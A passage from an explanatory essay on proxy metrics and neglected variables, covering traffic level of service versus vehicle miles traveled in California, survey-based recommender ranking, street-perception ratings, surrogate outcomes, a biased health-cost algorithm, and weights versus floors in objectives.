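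A simplified model of the junction shows what induced traffic could do to its grade. Suppose average delay is 6/(1 − *x*) seconds, where *x* is the share of the junction's capacity in use. At 90% of capacity the delay is 60 seconds. The new lanes raise capacity by 12.5%, so the same traffic now uses 80% of it and the delay is 30 seconds. Then new traffic arrives:

| Elasticity | Extra traffic | Delay after it arrives | Grade |
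|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 seconds | C |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 40 seconds | D |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 48 seconds | D |
| 1 | 12.5% | 60 seconds | E |

The published elasticities describe whole regions over many years, so a single junction can't be expected to match the table exactly. With an elasticity of 1, the city ends up with the same grade it started with, but the crossing is 12 feet longer and more cars drive past the flats. This resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because building the lanes changes the amount of traffic, which the forecast treated as fixed.

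The wider junction still has a benefit, because it carries 12.5% more vehicles and the people in them presumably have reasons for their trips. Level of service leaves this benefit out too, since it measures average delay, not how many people get through.

### California's switch from delay to distance

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public bodies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. For many years these studies treated a worse level of service as an environmental harm. Suppose a developer proposed 200 flats in a city centre, and their traffic would raise the delay at a busy junction from 54 seconds to 56. The junction's level of service would fall from D to E, and the developer might have to widen the junction or build fewer flats. The same flats beside an empty road at the edge of town would cause no such problem, even if their residents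 had to drive much further.

Senate Bill 743, which California enacted in 2013, required the state to replace level of service in these studies. The new metric is *vehicle miles traveled* (VMT), the total distance that people drive. According to the law firm Coblentz Law, the requirement took effect on 1 July 2020. If 400 people live in the flats and each drives 12 miles a day from the centre or 30 from the edge of town, the daily total is 4,800 miles for the central site and 12,000 for the outer one, so the central site now looks better.

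The change affects roads as well as buildings. Level of service counted faster traffic in a highway widening's favour, but the new metric counts the driving it induces against it. Whoever proposes the widening must estimate that driving and usually has to offset it. The state's preferred calculator applies the elasticity to existing traffic in the region. In Manville's example, 20 extra lane miles of freeway near Riverside would produce about 100 million more vehicle miles a year, or roughly 13,700 vehicles a day on each new lane.

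The evidence on how local governments have applied the law is much better than the evidence on whether people drive less because of it. *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* found that all the local governments that responded knew about the change, but some had got further than others in making it. Most of those that had set limits on VMT followed the state's recommendations closely. The officials and others interviewed agreed that the switch could make it easier to build in urban areas. But most local governments paid little attention to checking how much people drove once a development was finished. A development can therefore pass because a model predicts that its residents will drive less, often without anyone testing that prediction.

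The effect on housing is also disputed. Coblentz Law says the requirement is difficult for many projects outside areas with good public transport, and that a 2025 court ruling added to the uncertainty. A law passed that year, AB 130, lets developers offset driving by paying towards affordable housing in places where people drive less. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) warns that these fees could become a new obstacle to construction. By April 2026 legislators were considering a bill to limit when agencies could demand the payment, according to the Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's *AB 2552* (2026). Another law requires the state's housing department to study by 2028 how well VMT works as a metric for housing, according to a summary by the California Air Resources Board.

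### What the new metric leaves out

In the junction example, VMT would include the extra driving that the new lanes attract, but it would not measure the longer crossing. A mile driven at 45 miles per hour past a school counts the same as a mile at 20 past a field, and a mile in an electric car counts the same as one in an old diesel lorry.

VMT also leaves out why people travel. It falls by 40 miles whether someone cancels a 40-mile round trip to see her sister or takes the train instead of driving, although she misses the visit only if she cancels. Members of Manville's panel on both sides of the argument about elasticity pointed out that driving has benefits as well as drawbacks, and that VMT measures neither welfare nor how well a transport system works. A measure of welfare would have to weigh the value of each trip against its drawbacks, much as a system that recommends outings might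 subtract the trouble of getting there from the value of an outing.

If Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies here, heavy pressure to reduce VMT would lead to stopping people from going places, because that is the easiest way to bring VMT close to zero. No one in California proposes that, and the state's rules compare individual projects instead of minimising the total. But a city could cause a milder version by rejecting 100 homes because their residents would drive too much. Those people still have to live somewhere, and they may end up in a town outside the study and drive further.

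Even so, VMT is arguably a better proxy than driver delay for the harms California wanted to reduce. Other things equal, less driving means less fuel burned, less noise and fewer chances for a car to hit someone. Reducing delay can increase all three by inducing more traffic.

### The case for grading delay

Drivers' time matters, though critics of level of service sometimes write as if it didn't. The Federal Highway Administration describes travel time, speed and delay as measures of the time the public must spend to complete its trips. Duranton and Turner note that the average American household spent 161 person-minutes a day in a vehicle in 2001, and they cite research in which Americans ranked commuting among their least enjoyable activities. If the wider junction really saved 250 minutes in one busy quarter of an hour each working day, it would save more than 1,000 hours over 250 working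 days. Bus passengers in the same queue would save time too.

Engineers can also use delay to infer something about drivers' discomfort and fuel use. The City of SeaTac, in Washington State, describes delay as a surrogate for both.

The grade is also easy to calculate. An engineer needs only traffic counts, signal timings and a standard formula, while a convincing study of injuries might need hundreds of junctions. A city council can understand a D without any training, and the same delay at a signal gets the same letter wherever engineers use the same edition of the manual. However, Minnesota uses the letters only to compare junctions of the same type, and compares different types by their delay in seconds. The U.S. Department of Transportation calls level of service the longest-standing performance metric in transport and still considers it a potentially useful framework, although some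 agencies are reconsidering how they use it.

These arguments justify measuring delay, but not a rule that lets delay decide what to build. A department can consider other measures alongside delay, because the current *Highway Capacity Manual* also contains methods for pedestrians and cyclists. NACTO reports that Chicago's 2013 street manual recommends no minimum grade for drivers and limits pedestrians' delay to 60 seconds. Other qualities of a street, such as whether people enjoy walking along it, are harder to set a limit for, though researchers have asked many people to rate photographs of streets.

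### When the optimiser is a rulebook

An engineer with a target of D can stop once a design reaches it, while a ranking program keeps searching for a higher score. A fixed target should therefore be less harmful, but it rewards only changes that cross the grade boundary. The engineer has a strong reason to cut the delay from 56 seconds to 54, which earns the D, and none to cut it from 54 to 36, although the second change would save drivers nine times as much time.

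The forecasts also weaken this protection. If each widening attracts traffic, the junction may fail its target again, and the same rule then requires another lane. No single decision maximises traffic flow, but decades of them can bring a street much closer to that outcome. Widening is also much harder to undo than a bad ranking, which a company can reverse in an afternoon. A city that later narrows the road pays for construction twice, and by then people may have chosen homes and jobs that depend on driving.

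Engineers can use judgement in a way that a ranking program can't, and agencies often tell them to in official documents. In a Federal Highway Administration memo, *Level of Service on the National Highway System*, Mooney (2016) states that the agency has no minimum grade for projects on the country's main roads. The agency treats the targets in the Green Book, the standard highway design manual, as guidance only and says they may not be reasonable everywhere. Ohio tells designers, in its table of targets, to choose a grade that is practical for each location.

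Yet guidance can become a requirement as one body copies it from another. Heltzel traces the Green Book's targets into state and local rules, including those of Blacksburg, Virginia, which requires its local arterial roads to meet them. *Things DOTs say*, by the campaign group Transportation for America, claims that state transportation departments often insist they have to use level of service when they don't. Engineers also have a motive to follow the manual, because they can cite it to defend their decisions but have to defend any departure from it personally. A program follows its objective without needing such a motive, because it can't choose to depart from it.

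A public rule has an advantage over a private algorithm because outsiders can read it and argue for a better one. Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee (2025) did this for Ohio's transport department in *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements*. They recommended trying cheap measures such as better signal timing before major reconstruction, testing how sensitive the results are to higher or lower traffic, and taking more account of people who don't drive. The department could do all of this and still keep the grade, but a forecast of failure would be less likely to lead straight to a wider road.

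Street design rules take longer to change than a computer program because many governments each keep their own. A company that replaces its ranking objective can apply the new one to every user at once. SB 743 removed level of service, a grade for traffic delay, from environmental reviews across California, but all the local governments in the study of its implementation still use it for other purposes. A block of flats can therefore pass the state's test, which measures how much driving it adds, and still have to go through a city's test for delay.

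## Measuring and modelling a neglected variable

Even when a feed is known to reduce people's sleep, a ranking system needs an estimate of the effect for every video and every viewer to determine which videos to show less often. That includes the millions of viewers nobody has asked about their sleep. A road department similarly needs estimates for a junction it hasn't built yet. In both cases, someone has to measure the neglected variable in a few places and build a model that estimates it everywhere else.

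An organisation can measure or model a neglected variable in five common ways. It can survey a sample of people, rate the videos or streets directly, predict a slow effect from early signs of it, replace its target with a better one, or try to infer what people had in mind when they acted.

### Asking a few people and predicting everyone else's answers

Many platforms ask a small random sample of viewers a single question and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. At the workshop of platform experts mentioned earlier, five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

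Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It turns each answer into a yes or a no, and gives extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. It then trains a small model to predict that yes or no from the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the viewer will do. Those predictions exist for every viewer and video, so the small model can estimate the answer even where nobody has given one.

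Meta had previously guessed people's interests using rules of thumb. When these rules identified a video as a match, the people surveyed agreed only 48.3% of the time. The model raised this to 63.2%, though more than a third of its matches are still wrong. It also raised the share of true matches found from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. All of these figures come from Meta itself.

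The main difficulty is that few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days. A model can't learn her tastes from so few answers, so it has to predict her answers from those that similar viewers gave about similar videos.

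Questionnaire answers can also have too little influence on a model that learns from clicks as well, because clicks are far more numerous. Li and colleagues therefore reserve part of the model for the answers, so that training on clicks can't overwrite what that part learns. A further training step nudges the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying.

Even so, these models predict individual answers badly. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful for ranking. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the 1% of videos with the best predictions will on average get ratings about half a standard deviation above the mean. But the predictions would be a poor basis for telling a viewer that she will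 regret a particular video.

The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 keen viewers, of whom 90% are satisfied, and 1,000 reluctant ones, of whom 50% are. Forty keen viewers answer, 36 of them satisfied, and 10 reluctant viewers answer, 5 of them satisfied. The survey then shows that 41 of 50 viewers, or 82%, are satisfied, when the true figure for all 2,000 is 70%.

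The usual correction weights each answer by one divided by the probability of answering. Each keen answer then counts as 25 people and each reluctant one as 100, so the estimate becomes

(36 × 25 + 5 × 100) / (40 × 25 + 10 × 100) = 70%

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) applies this correction at TikTok by training a second model to predict who will answer. The correction assumes that the reluctant people who answer resemble those who don't. If the angriest ones never answer, it gives extra weight to the few contented ones who do, and the estimate stays too high. It also makes the estimate noisier, because one careless tap can count as 100 people's answers.

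Weighting can't correct for videos the service never asks about. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so it misses the videos that people skip at once. The viewers who remain may be unusually loyal. Fortune (2019) reports that fans of YouTube stars typically give glowing survey answers, even about stars whose videos trouble advertisers and critics. Their satisfaction may be real, but a high average can reflect who watches a channel more than what the channel does for them.

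Question wording matters too. Platforms at the workshop had often found that answers differed greatly depending on whether they asked if a post makes the reader angry or if it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. Most videos meet a low standard such as "worth your time", so the answers do little to separate good videos from very good ones. This may be why YouTube once offered mostly superlatives as answer options, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

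A more basic limitation is that people answer only the question they are asked. Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a particular video. Li and colleagues tested their system for a week in two settings. In one of them, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and watch time rose by 0.56%, both of which the researchers count as improvements. But viewers who like each video slightly more and watch for longer may also lose sleep, and a question about a single video would not reveal that.

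Questions about life as a whole are too broad to pick up the effect of most ranking changes without a large sample. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a ranking typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, and detecting an effect that small takes thousands of people in each group. A compromise is to ask users about their last session when they next open the app. This covers the whole evening and lets a night pass before the viewer judges it, but it gives only one answer for perhaps a hundred videos.

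### Rating the thing itself

Some effects on welfare depend more on the product or place than on the person. A street full of lorries is noisy for nearly everyone who walks along it, so a city can rate the street's noise once and use that rating for everybody.

*The Shortest Path to Happiness* (Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello, 2014) used this approach to recommend walking routes in central London. Map services usually suggest the shortest route, regardless of whether the walk is pleasant. The researchers used a website where visitors compared two street scenes and voted for the one that was more beautiful, quieter or happier. In four months, 3,301 people voted.

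The researchers divided central London into 532 squares, each 200 metres across, and gave each square a score for beauty, quiet and happiness. To plan a walk, their program lists possible routes from the shortest upwards and works out the average rank of the squares on each one. It stops when longer routes barely improve the average rank, and recommends the best route found so far.

Quercia and colleagues tried this on 190 walks between well-known landmarks. The recommended routes were 12% longer on average, which they estimated added about seven and a half minutes. The beautiful routes scored 30% higher for beauty than the shortest ones, the quiet routes 26% higher for quiet, and the happy routes 30% higher for happiness.

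If the extra 12% takes seven and a half minutes, the average walk lasted about an hour. For destinations one kilometre away, the pleasant routes were about 40% longer, which adds some 400 metres, or five minutes at the researchers' walking pace. The added time is similar, but it makes up a larger share of a short trip.

The researchers measured the 26–30% gains with the same scores that the program used to choose the routes, so the gains don't show that anyone enjoyed the walk more. In a separate, more informative test, 30 participants looked at maps of several routes from Euston Square to Tate Modern without knowing which was which, and rated them for imaginary situations, such as cheering up a friend. The shortest route did worst in every situation. For quiet, the route designed to be quiet had a median rating of 3, compared with 1 for the shortest. However, nobody took the walks, so the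 study can't show whether the participants would have felt happier on arrival.

Voters also judged quiet from photographs, so they could see traffic and trees but not hear a ventilation fan or a pub. Each photograph shows only one moment, and participants pointed out that Fleet Street can be beautiful or colourless depending on the time of day. The program also can't tell whether walking from one grid square to the next means crossing a large, busy road.

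Collecting votes is slow, so researchers often train a model to predict them. Quercia and colleagues tried to predict a square's beauty from Flickr photographs, using the number of pictures and the share of their tags that expressed positive or negative emotions. These accounted for 31% of the variation in beauty scores. The method needed no votes in a new city. In Boston, 54 participants gave its route a median rating of 3, compared with 1 for the shortest route, but participants in London were neutral about the Flickr route. Such a model also depends on where people take photographs, which may not be where they live or walk to work.

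Place Pulse is a much larger collection of street ratings. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo introduced it in *The Collaborative Image of The City* (2013) to map inequality between neighbourhoods. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) describes its second version, in which 81,630 online volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons between pairs of street images, answering six questions that included "Which place looks safer?" and "Which place looks more depressing?"

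Even a million comparisons are few for about 111,000 images. Each image appears in 21 comparisons on average, or between three and four per question. The comparisons are therefore more useful for training a model to identify what safe-looking streets have in common than for scoring any one street.

Once such a model exists, researchers can easily apply it almost anywhere, but the results can mislead. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an early model, Streetscore, learned mainly from images of New York and Boston, which limits its accuracy in other parts of the world. *Influencing factors of urban safety perception* used a model trained on Place Pulse to score street images from 37,924 points in Nanchang, China. Those scores estimate how Place Pulse's online volunteers would compare the pictures. Finding out whether Nanchang's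 residents feel safe on those streets would require asking them.

The question also doesn't specify what the place is safe from. A volunteer may be thinking of robbery, while a road department wants to know about cars. A wide, clean, well-lit road could look safe to the volunteer and still be dangerous to cross.

### Predicting a slow effect from early signs

Surveys and ratings help little when an effect takes months to appear. An organisation can instead run one long experiment, record both the early signs and the eventual outcome, and fit a model that links them. It can then run short tests and use the model to predict their long-term results. A *surrogate* is an early, measurable outcome that stands in for a later one.

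Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured and modelled a neglected effect of the advertisements on Google's search pages. Extra ads can bring more clicks at first by giving people more to click on. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore all ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Seeing good ads makes people pay more attention to later ones.

The researchers measured this learning by showing different ads to two random groups of users for a long period. They then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what people had learned.

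The researchers found that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had seen and clicked, judged by each ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google can measure changes in ad quality in a short test, so the researchers built a model that uses these measurements to predict how much people will eventually click. As a result, Google cut the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages by 50%. The researchers argue that cuts like this can be neutral or even good for revenue in the long run. For example, if extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately but people gradually learn to click 8% less often, revenue ends up 3.4% lower than before the ads were added.

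Setting up this method requires waiting for the slow effect at least once, while some users get the worse version. The method also measures only the long-term outcome that the organisation chose. Google, for example, learned how ads affect users' future clicks on ads, which reflects annoyance only to the extent that annoyed users stop clicking.

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose a change affects the late outcome partly through the surrogate and partly in other ways. Then

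change in outcome = *b* × change in surrogate + *d*

where *b* is how much the outcome moves for each unit of the surrogate, and *d* is the effect that bypasses the surrogate. A forecast from the surrogate alone assumes that *d* is zero.

For example, suppose the outcome is the percentage of users who say after a year that they are glad they have a video app, and the surrogate is minutes watched per day. In a long experiment with better recommendations, people watched five minutes more per day and the percentage rose by one point, so the service sets *b* at 0.2 points per minute. It then tests autoplay. Viewing rises by ten minutes a day, and the model predicts a gain of two points. But autoplay also keeps people up late, which lowers the percentage by five points, so the true change is 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3 points.

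The short test would not reveal the mistake. Minutes were a good surrogate when the change was better recommendations but a bad one when it was autoplay, because the two add minutes for different reasons. If the service had estimated *b* from ordinary logs instead of an experiment, the estimate might have been wrong even for better recommendations, since people who already love the app will both watch more and be glad to have it.

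A short-term change in a metric can even be a bad surrogate for the long-term change in the same metric. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked sensational, tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. A company that judged either change by its first month would have made the wrong choice.

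### Replacing the target

Sometimes an organisation already has data on something closer to what it wants, and the simplest fix is to train the model to predict that instead. California made this kind of change when it switched from driver delay to vehicle miles travelled. The best-documented case comes from American health care.

Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. To choose the patients, many use software that predicts who will cost the most next year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sick people tend to cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White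 ones.

The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 less a year than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the program gave them lower scores. Among patients whose scores were high enough to qualify them automatically for the extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

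The researchers then estimated what a fairer selection would look like. They replaced healthier White patients on the list with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That calculation measures the gap, but a hospital can't run a programme by swapping patients according to race. The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, and this removed 84% of the bias by their measure.

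This method can take little work, since the hospital already had the diagnoses and needed no new survey or experiment. The hard part is noticing that the target is wrong, because an engineer who checks only how well the program predicts costs will find that it works.

The new target is also a proxy, and it can carry over part of the old problem, because a record lists a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Suppose two people each have four conditions, but one rarely sees a doctor and has only two on record. A model trained on diagnoses will rate her as half as ill as the other person, for much the same reason that the old model predicted low costs for her.

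Need may not be the right target either. If the programme greatly helps people with moderate diabetes but hardly helps people with advanced heart failure, choosing the sickest patients will waste some of its places. To find out who benefits, the hospital would have to offer the programme to some eligible patients at random and compare their outcomes with those of the patients who weren't offered it.

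### Inferring the state of mind behind the behaviour

All four methods so far need something beyond the behaviour a system already optimises, such as survey answers, ratings, a long experiment or medical records. Working out from clicks alone what people really want would be much cheaper, if a service could do it.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Inversion Problem* (2024), explain why a neglected variable is hard to model. Designers build recommenders to predict clicks because they want to know what people prefer, but people sometimes click mindlessly. Designers of software that imitates radiologists want to capture the radiologists' considered judgement, but the software predicts the diagnoses they make in the moment, including those they make when tired. In both cases the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't contain. Mental states produce behaviour, so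 the model has to work backwards from behaviour, or *invert* the process, to recover them.

The difficulty is that different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the probability that a viewer presses play depends on the sum of two things, how much she values the video on reflection (*u*) and how strongly the screen tempts her (*t*):

probability of playing = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u* + *t*))

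If she presses play 80% of the time, *u* + *t* must be about 1.4. She might value the video at 1.4 and feel no temptation. Or she might value it at −1.4 and feel a temptation of 2.8, in which case she would, on reflection, rather not watch. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. The service should recommend the video in the first case and hide it in the second.

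To separate the two, someone has to observe her in another situation and assume something about how the situations differ. For example, the service could ask her each morning to choose what it will offer her that evening. Suppose she includes the video 20% of the time. If her considered wishes are the same at both times, and nothing tempts her in the morning, then *u* is −1.4 and *t* is 2.8.

But that conclusion depends on the assumptions. Perhaps she doesn't foresee in the morning how tired she will be, and by evening she needs something undemanding. Then 1.4 is her real value and the morning choice was the mistake. Both readings fit the same observations. Asking her the next day may help, but only if her judgement then is the one that should count, which data can't establish.

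The earlier model of an impulsive and a reflective self also depends on an assumption of this kind, that the reflective self decides when to open the app.

Some recent systems try to infer satisfaction from behaviour anyway. *MTRec* (2025) describes a model that tries to infer a "mental reward" from behaviour, on the grounds that people aren't always satisfied with the videos they click on. Because the model can learn from the same data as an ordinary recommender, anything it recovers about satisfaction must come from its assumptions about how satisfaction shapes behaviour. In a live test on a short-video platform, it raised average viewing time by about 7%, which the paper presents as evidence of better recommendations. But viewing time would also rise if the feed became more tempting without becoming more satisfying.

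In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collect far richer data. Their system records a person's computer activity for several days, and a language model writes short factual notes about it. The model groups notes that seem related or contradictory, suggests a motive for each group, then groups the motives and repeats the process. It might infer that a student who gets a chatbot to do her homework wants to learn but has taken on too much.

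In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, these inferences scored higher than an existing method for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37) but slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). The researchers also observed 12 people for at least four days each and suggested actions that software could take for them. Participants rated these actions as better at addressing their underlying needs than actions suggested by an agent without the inferences.

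Richer data reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who juggles administrative tasks. This suggests that she takes on too much if a note shows she has volunteered for more work, or that she is procrastinating if a note mentions neglected priorities. The system needs her own judgement to choose between these readings, so it depends on a stated preference again. It also has to monitor everything on her screen, which many people would refuse however good its suggestions were.

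Inference from behaviour is most useful for choosing what to ask. A service that suspects that one group of viewers is watching compulsively can survey that group more heavily, instead of treating the suspicion as a measurement.

### Two checks before using a model

A model that fits its own survey well may still be measuring the wrong thing. It is more convincing if it also predicts outcomes that were not used to build it. For instance, *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026) notes that the first Place Pulse ratings of how safe a street looks correlated with crime statistics. The volunteers had seen only pictures, so this is some evidence that their impressions track real danger, though from crime rather than traffic.

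The choice of outcome matters a great deal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. They tested whether a user's answer helped predict if she would return to watch videos the next day.

| Answer added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely she is to return for more posts like this | 83.0% |
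| How well the video matches her interests | 78.2% |
| Whether the video was worth her time | 78.0% |

Of the three questions, only the one about returning helped predict return, which is itself a behaviour metric. Someone who expects to come back tomorrow may be looking forward to it, or may know that she can't stop. The "worth your time" question could be a better measure of welfare and still fail to predict return, because people return to things that aren't worth their time. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only next-day return and a 14-day experiment, and don't establish any longer-term value to users.

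Other tests have the same weakness. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tests a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data over seven days on a short-video platform. It reports gains in retention, time in the app, watch time, likes and comments, which it classes as measures of user satisfaction. But the correction would be unnecessary if watch time were a good measure of satisfaction. Models of lost sleep or regret could be tested against independent outcomes, such as bedtimes recorded by a sample of volunteers, or whether people with high predicted regret later delete the app.

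A service can also test the model on cases where it disagrees with the old proxy. It can take videos that people watch for a long time but that the model predicts they will regret, and ask a new sample of their viewers whether they regret watching. If those viewers are no more regretful than anyone else, the model adds no information beyond watch time, however well it performs on average.

The second check is to find the groups the model fails for, because a good average can hide them. Yu and colleagues did this at TikTok for the quarter of users least likely to answer a survey. The table shows how far the average prediction for these users was above or below the rate at which they gave each answer.

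| What the model predicts | Before correcting for non-response | After |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer dislikes the video | 7% too low | 2% too low |
| The viewer finds it sexual | 74% too low | 46% too low |
| The viewer finds it inappropriate | 57% too high | 30% too low |

The correction improved the predictions in every row. For sexual content, the corrected predictions were only 2% too high across all users, but that overall figure does not show that they miss almost half of the complaints from reluctant users. This check covers only the reluctant users who answered, and the model may be even less accurate for those who never do.

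New or infrequent users are another group to examine. Bakhshi and colleagues measured how often their model scored a user who returned above one who didn't, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. With the best survey question added, the model was right 86% of the time for users overall, but only 70% for people with little history on the platform. Platforms at the workshop found that accuracy also varied by subject, for example between posts about cats and posts about politics.

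People may rate the same street differently. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025) cites research in which women gave lower safety ratings than men did to scenes that already scored badly. An average score would make those streets look safer than they feel to women. A city that used the average to plan walking routes could send women down streets they would rather avoid.

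This check has to compare the model's predictions with the outcome people want, not with the data used to train it. The health-care program passed when researchers compared predicted costs with actual costs for each race, and failed only when they compared its scores with patients' health. Where a model fails for a group, the organisation can survey more people in that group and retrain the model. Until that works, the organisation can avoid using the model for decisions about them, although those decisions will then still depend on the old proxy.

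## Putting the model into the objective

A model of a neglected variable helps only if it changes what a system does. Suppose a model correctly predicts what share of viewers will call each of the two videos from the start worth their time. The share is 30% for video A, which people watch for 12 minutes, and 80% for video B, which they watch for 8 minutes. The service could use these predictions in four ways.

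It could add a *weighted term* to the score, so that each video scores its expected minutes plus *w* times the share of satisfied viewers. A then scores 12 + 0.3*w* and B scores 8 + 0.8*w*, so B scores higher if *w* is more than 8. Whoever picks the weight decides how many minutes of viewing to give up for one more satisfied viewer.

It could set a *floor*, for example by showing only videos that it expects at least half of viewers to call worth their time. This rules out A without anyone having to choose a weight for satisfaction.

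It could *abstain*, which means showing nothing unless a video will probably leave the viewer better off than what she would do instead. Video B might pass that test at seven in the evening, but both videos might fail it at one in the morning, when the alternative is sleep.

Or it could leave the ranking alone and add a *separate intervention*, such as a message telling people to go to bed.

| Approach | What the designer has to know |
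|---|---|
| Weighted term | How much of the proxy to give up for a little more of the neglected variable |
| Floor | The lowest acceptable level of the neglected variable |
| Abstaining | What the person would do otherwise, and how good that would be for her |
| Separate intervention | How people will react, and how the optimising system will respond to their reaction |

The approaches also tolerate different errors in the model. If every prediction is ten percentage points too high, a weighted score still ranks the videos in the same order, because each score rises by the same amount. But a floor of 50% would let in videos that only 40% of viewers find worth their time.

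### Weights and floors

The four-attribute feed from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how accurate a weight or a floor has to be. Its attributes are revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Total value is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The calculations that follow are worked examples and don't come from the paper.

Suppose the designer can now model C and D, and the feed maximises A + B + *w*(C + D). The optimiser makes C and D each *w* times as large as A and B, so the final value is

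14.14 × (1 + *w*) / √(1 + *w*²)

| Rule for C and D | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Weight 0.25 | (6.9, 6.9, 1.7, 1.7) | 17.1 |
| Weight 0.5 | (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) | 19.0 |
| Weight 1 (correct) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| Weight 2 | (3.2, 3.2, 6.3, 6.3) | 19.0 |
| Weight 4 | (1.7, 1.7, 6.9, 6.9) | 17.1 |
| No weight, floor of 4 | (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4) | 19.7 |

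A weight of 0.25 recovers about half of what the feed loses by ignoring C and D. A weight of 2, twice the correct value, does as well as a weight of 0.5. So as long as the budget penalises extremes, a designer who is unsure of the right weight has little reason to leave it at zero.

The floor does even better than a weight of a half, although the objective still gives C and D no value. The optimiser lowers both to exactly 4 and spends the rest of the budget on A and B. A floor can be too high, though. With a floor of 6 the total value is still 19.5, but with a floor of 7 it drops to 16.0, because almost nothing is left for revenue and engagement quality. A floor of 8 is impossible to meet.

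In this example a floor of 4 has exactly the same effect as a weight of about 0.69. The choice between them starts to matter when circumstances change and nobody updates the rule.

| Change | Best possible value | Weight of 0.69 | Floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Budget falls from 100 to 36 | 12 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| Budget rises from 100 to 400 | 40 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Objective counts A and B five times as much | 20 | 15.9 | 19.7 |

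The weight works better than the floor when the amount to share out changes, because all four attributes grow or shrink together. With the floor, C and D stay at 4 even when the feed could easily provide 10 of each. The last row shows what happens if advertisers start to pay more and the company responds by multiplying the importance of revenue and engagement in its objective by five. People's welfare depends on the same things as before, but the old weight on C and D now counts for a fifth as much relative to the rest of the objective. With the weight, both fall to about 1, while the floor keeps them at 4.

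Using the weight and the floor together gives the better result in every row except the one where the budget shrinks. A floor is especially attractive for an input that people can't do without, such as time to cross a road. The 60-second limit on pedestrians' delay in Chicago's street manual works like a floor because no saving in drivers' time can justify exceeding it.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains how to guarantee every type of content a minimum visibility in a ranked list. The aim is fairness, which includes showing people a variety of viewpoints. Each position in the list is given a visibility, roughly the chance that the user notices it. For each type of content, the visibilities of the positions it holds must add up to at least the minimum.

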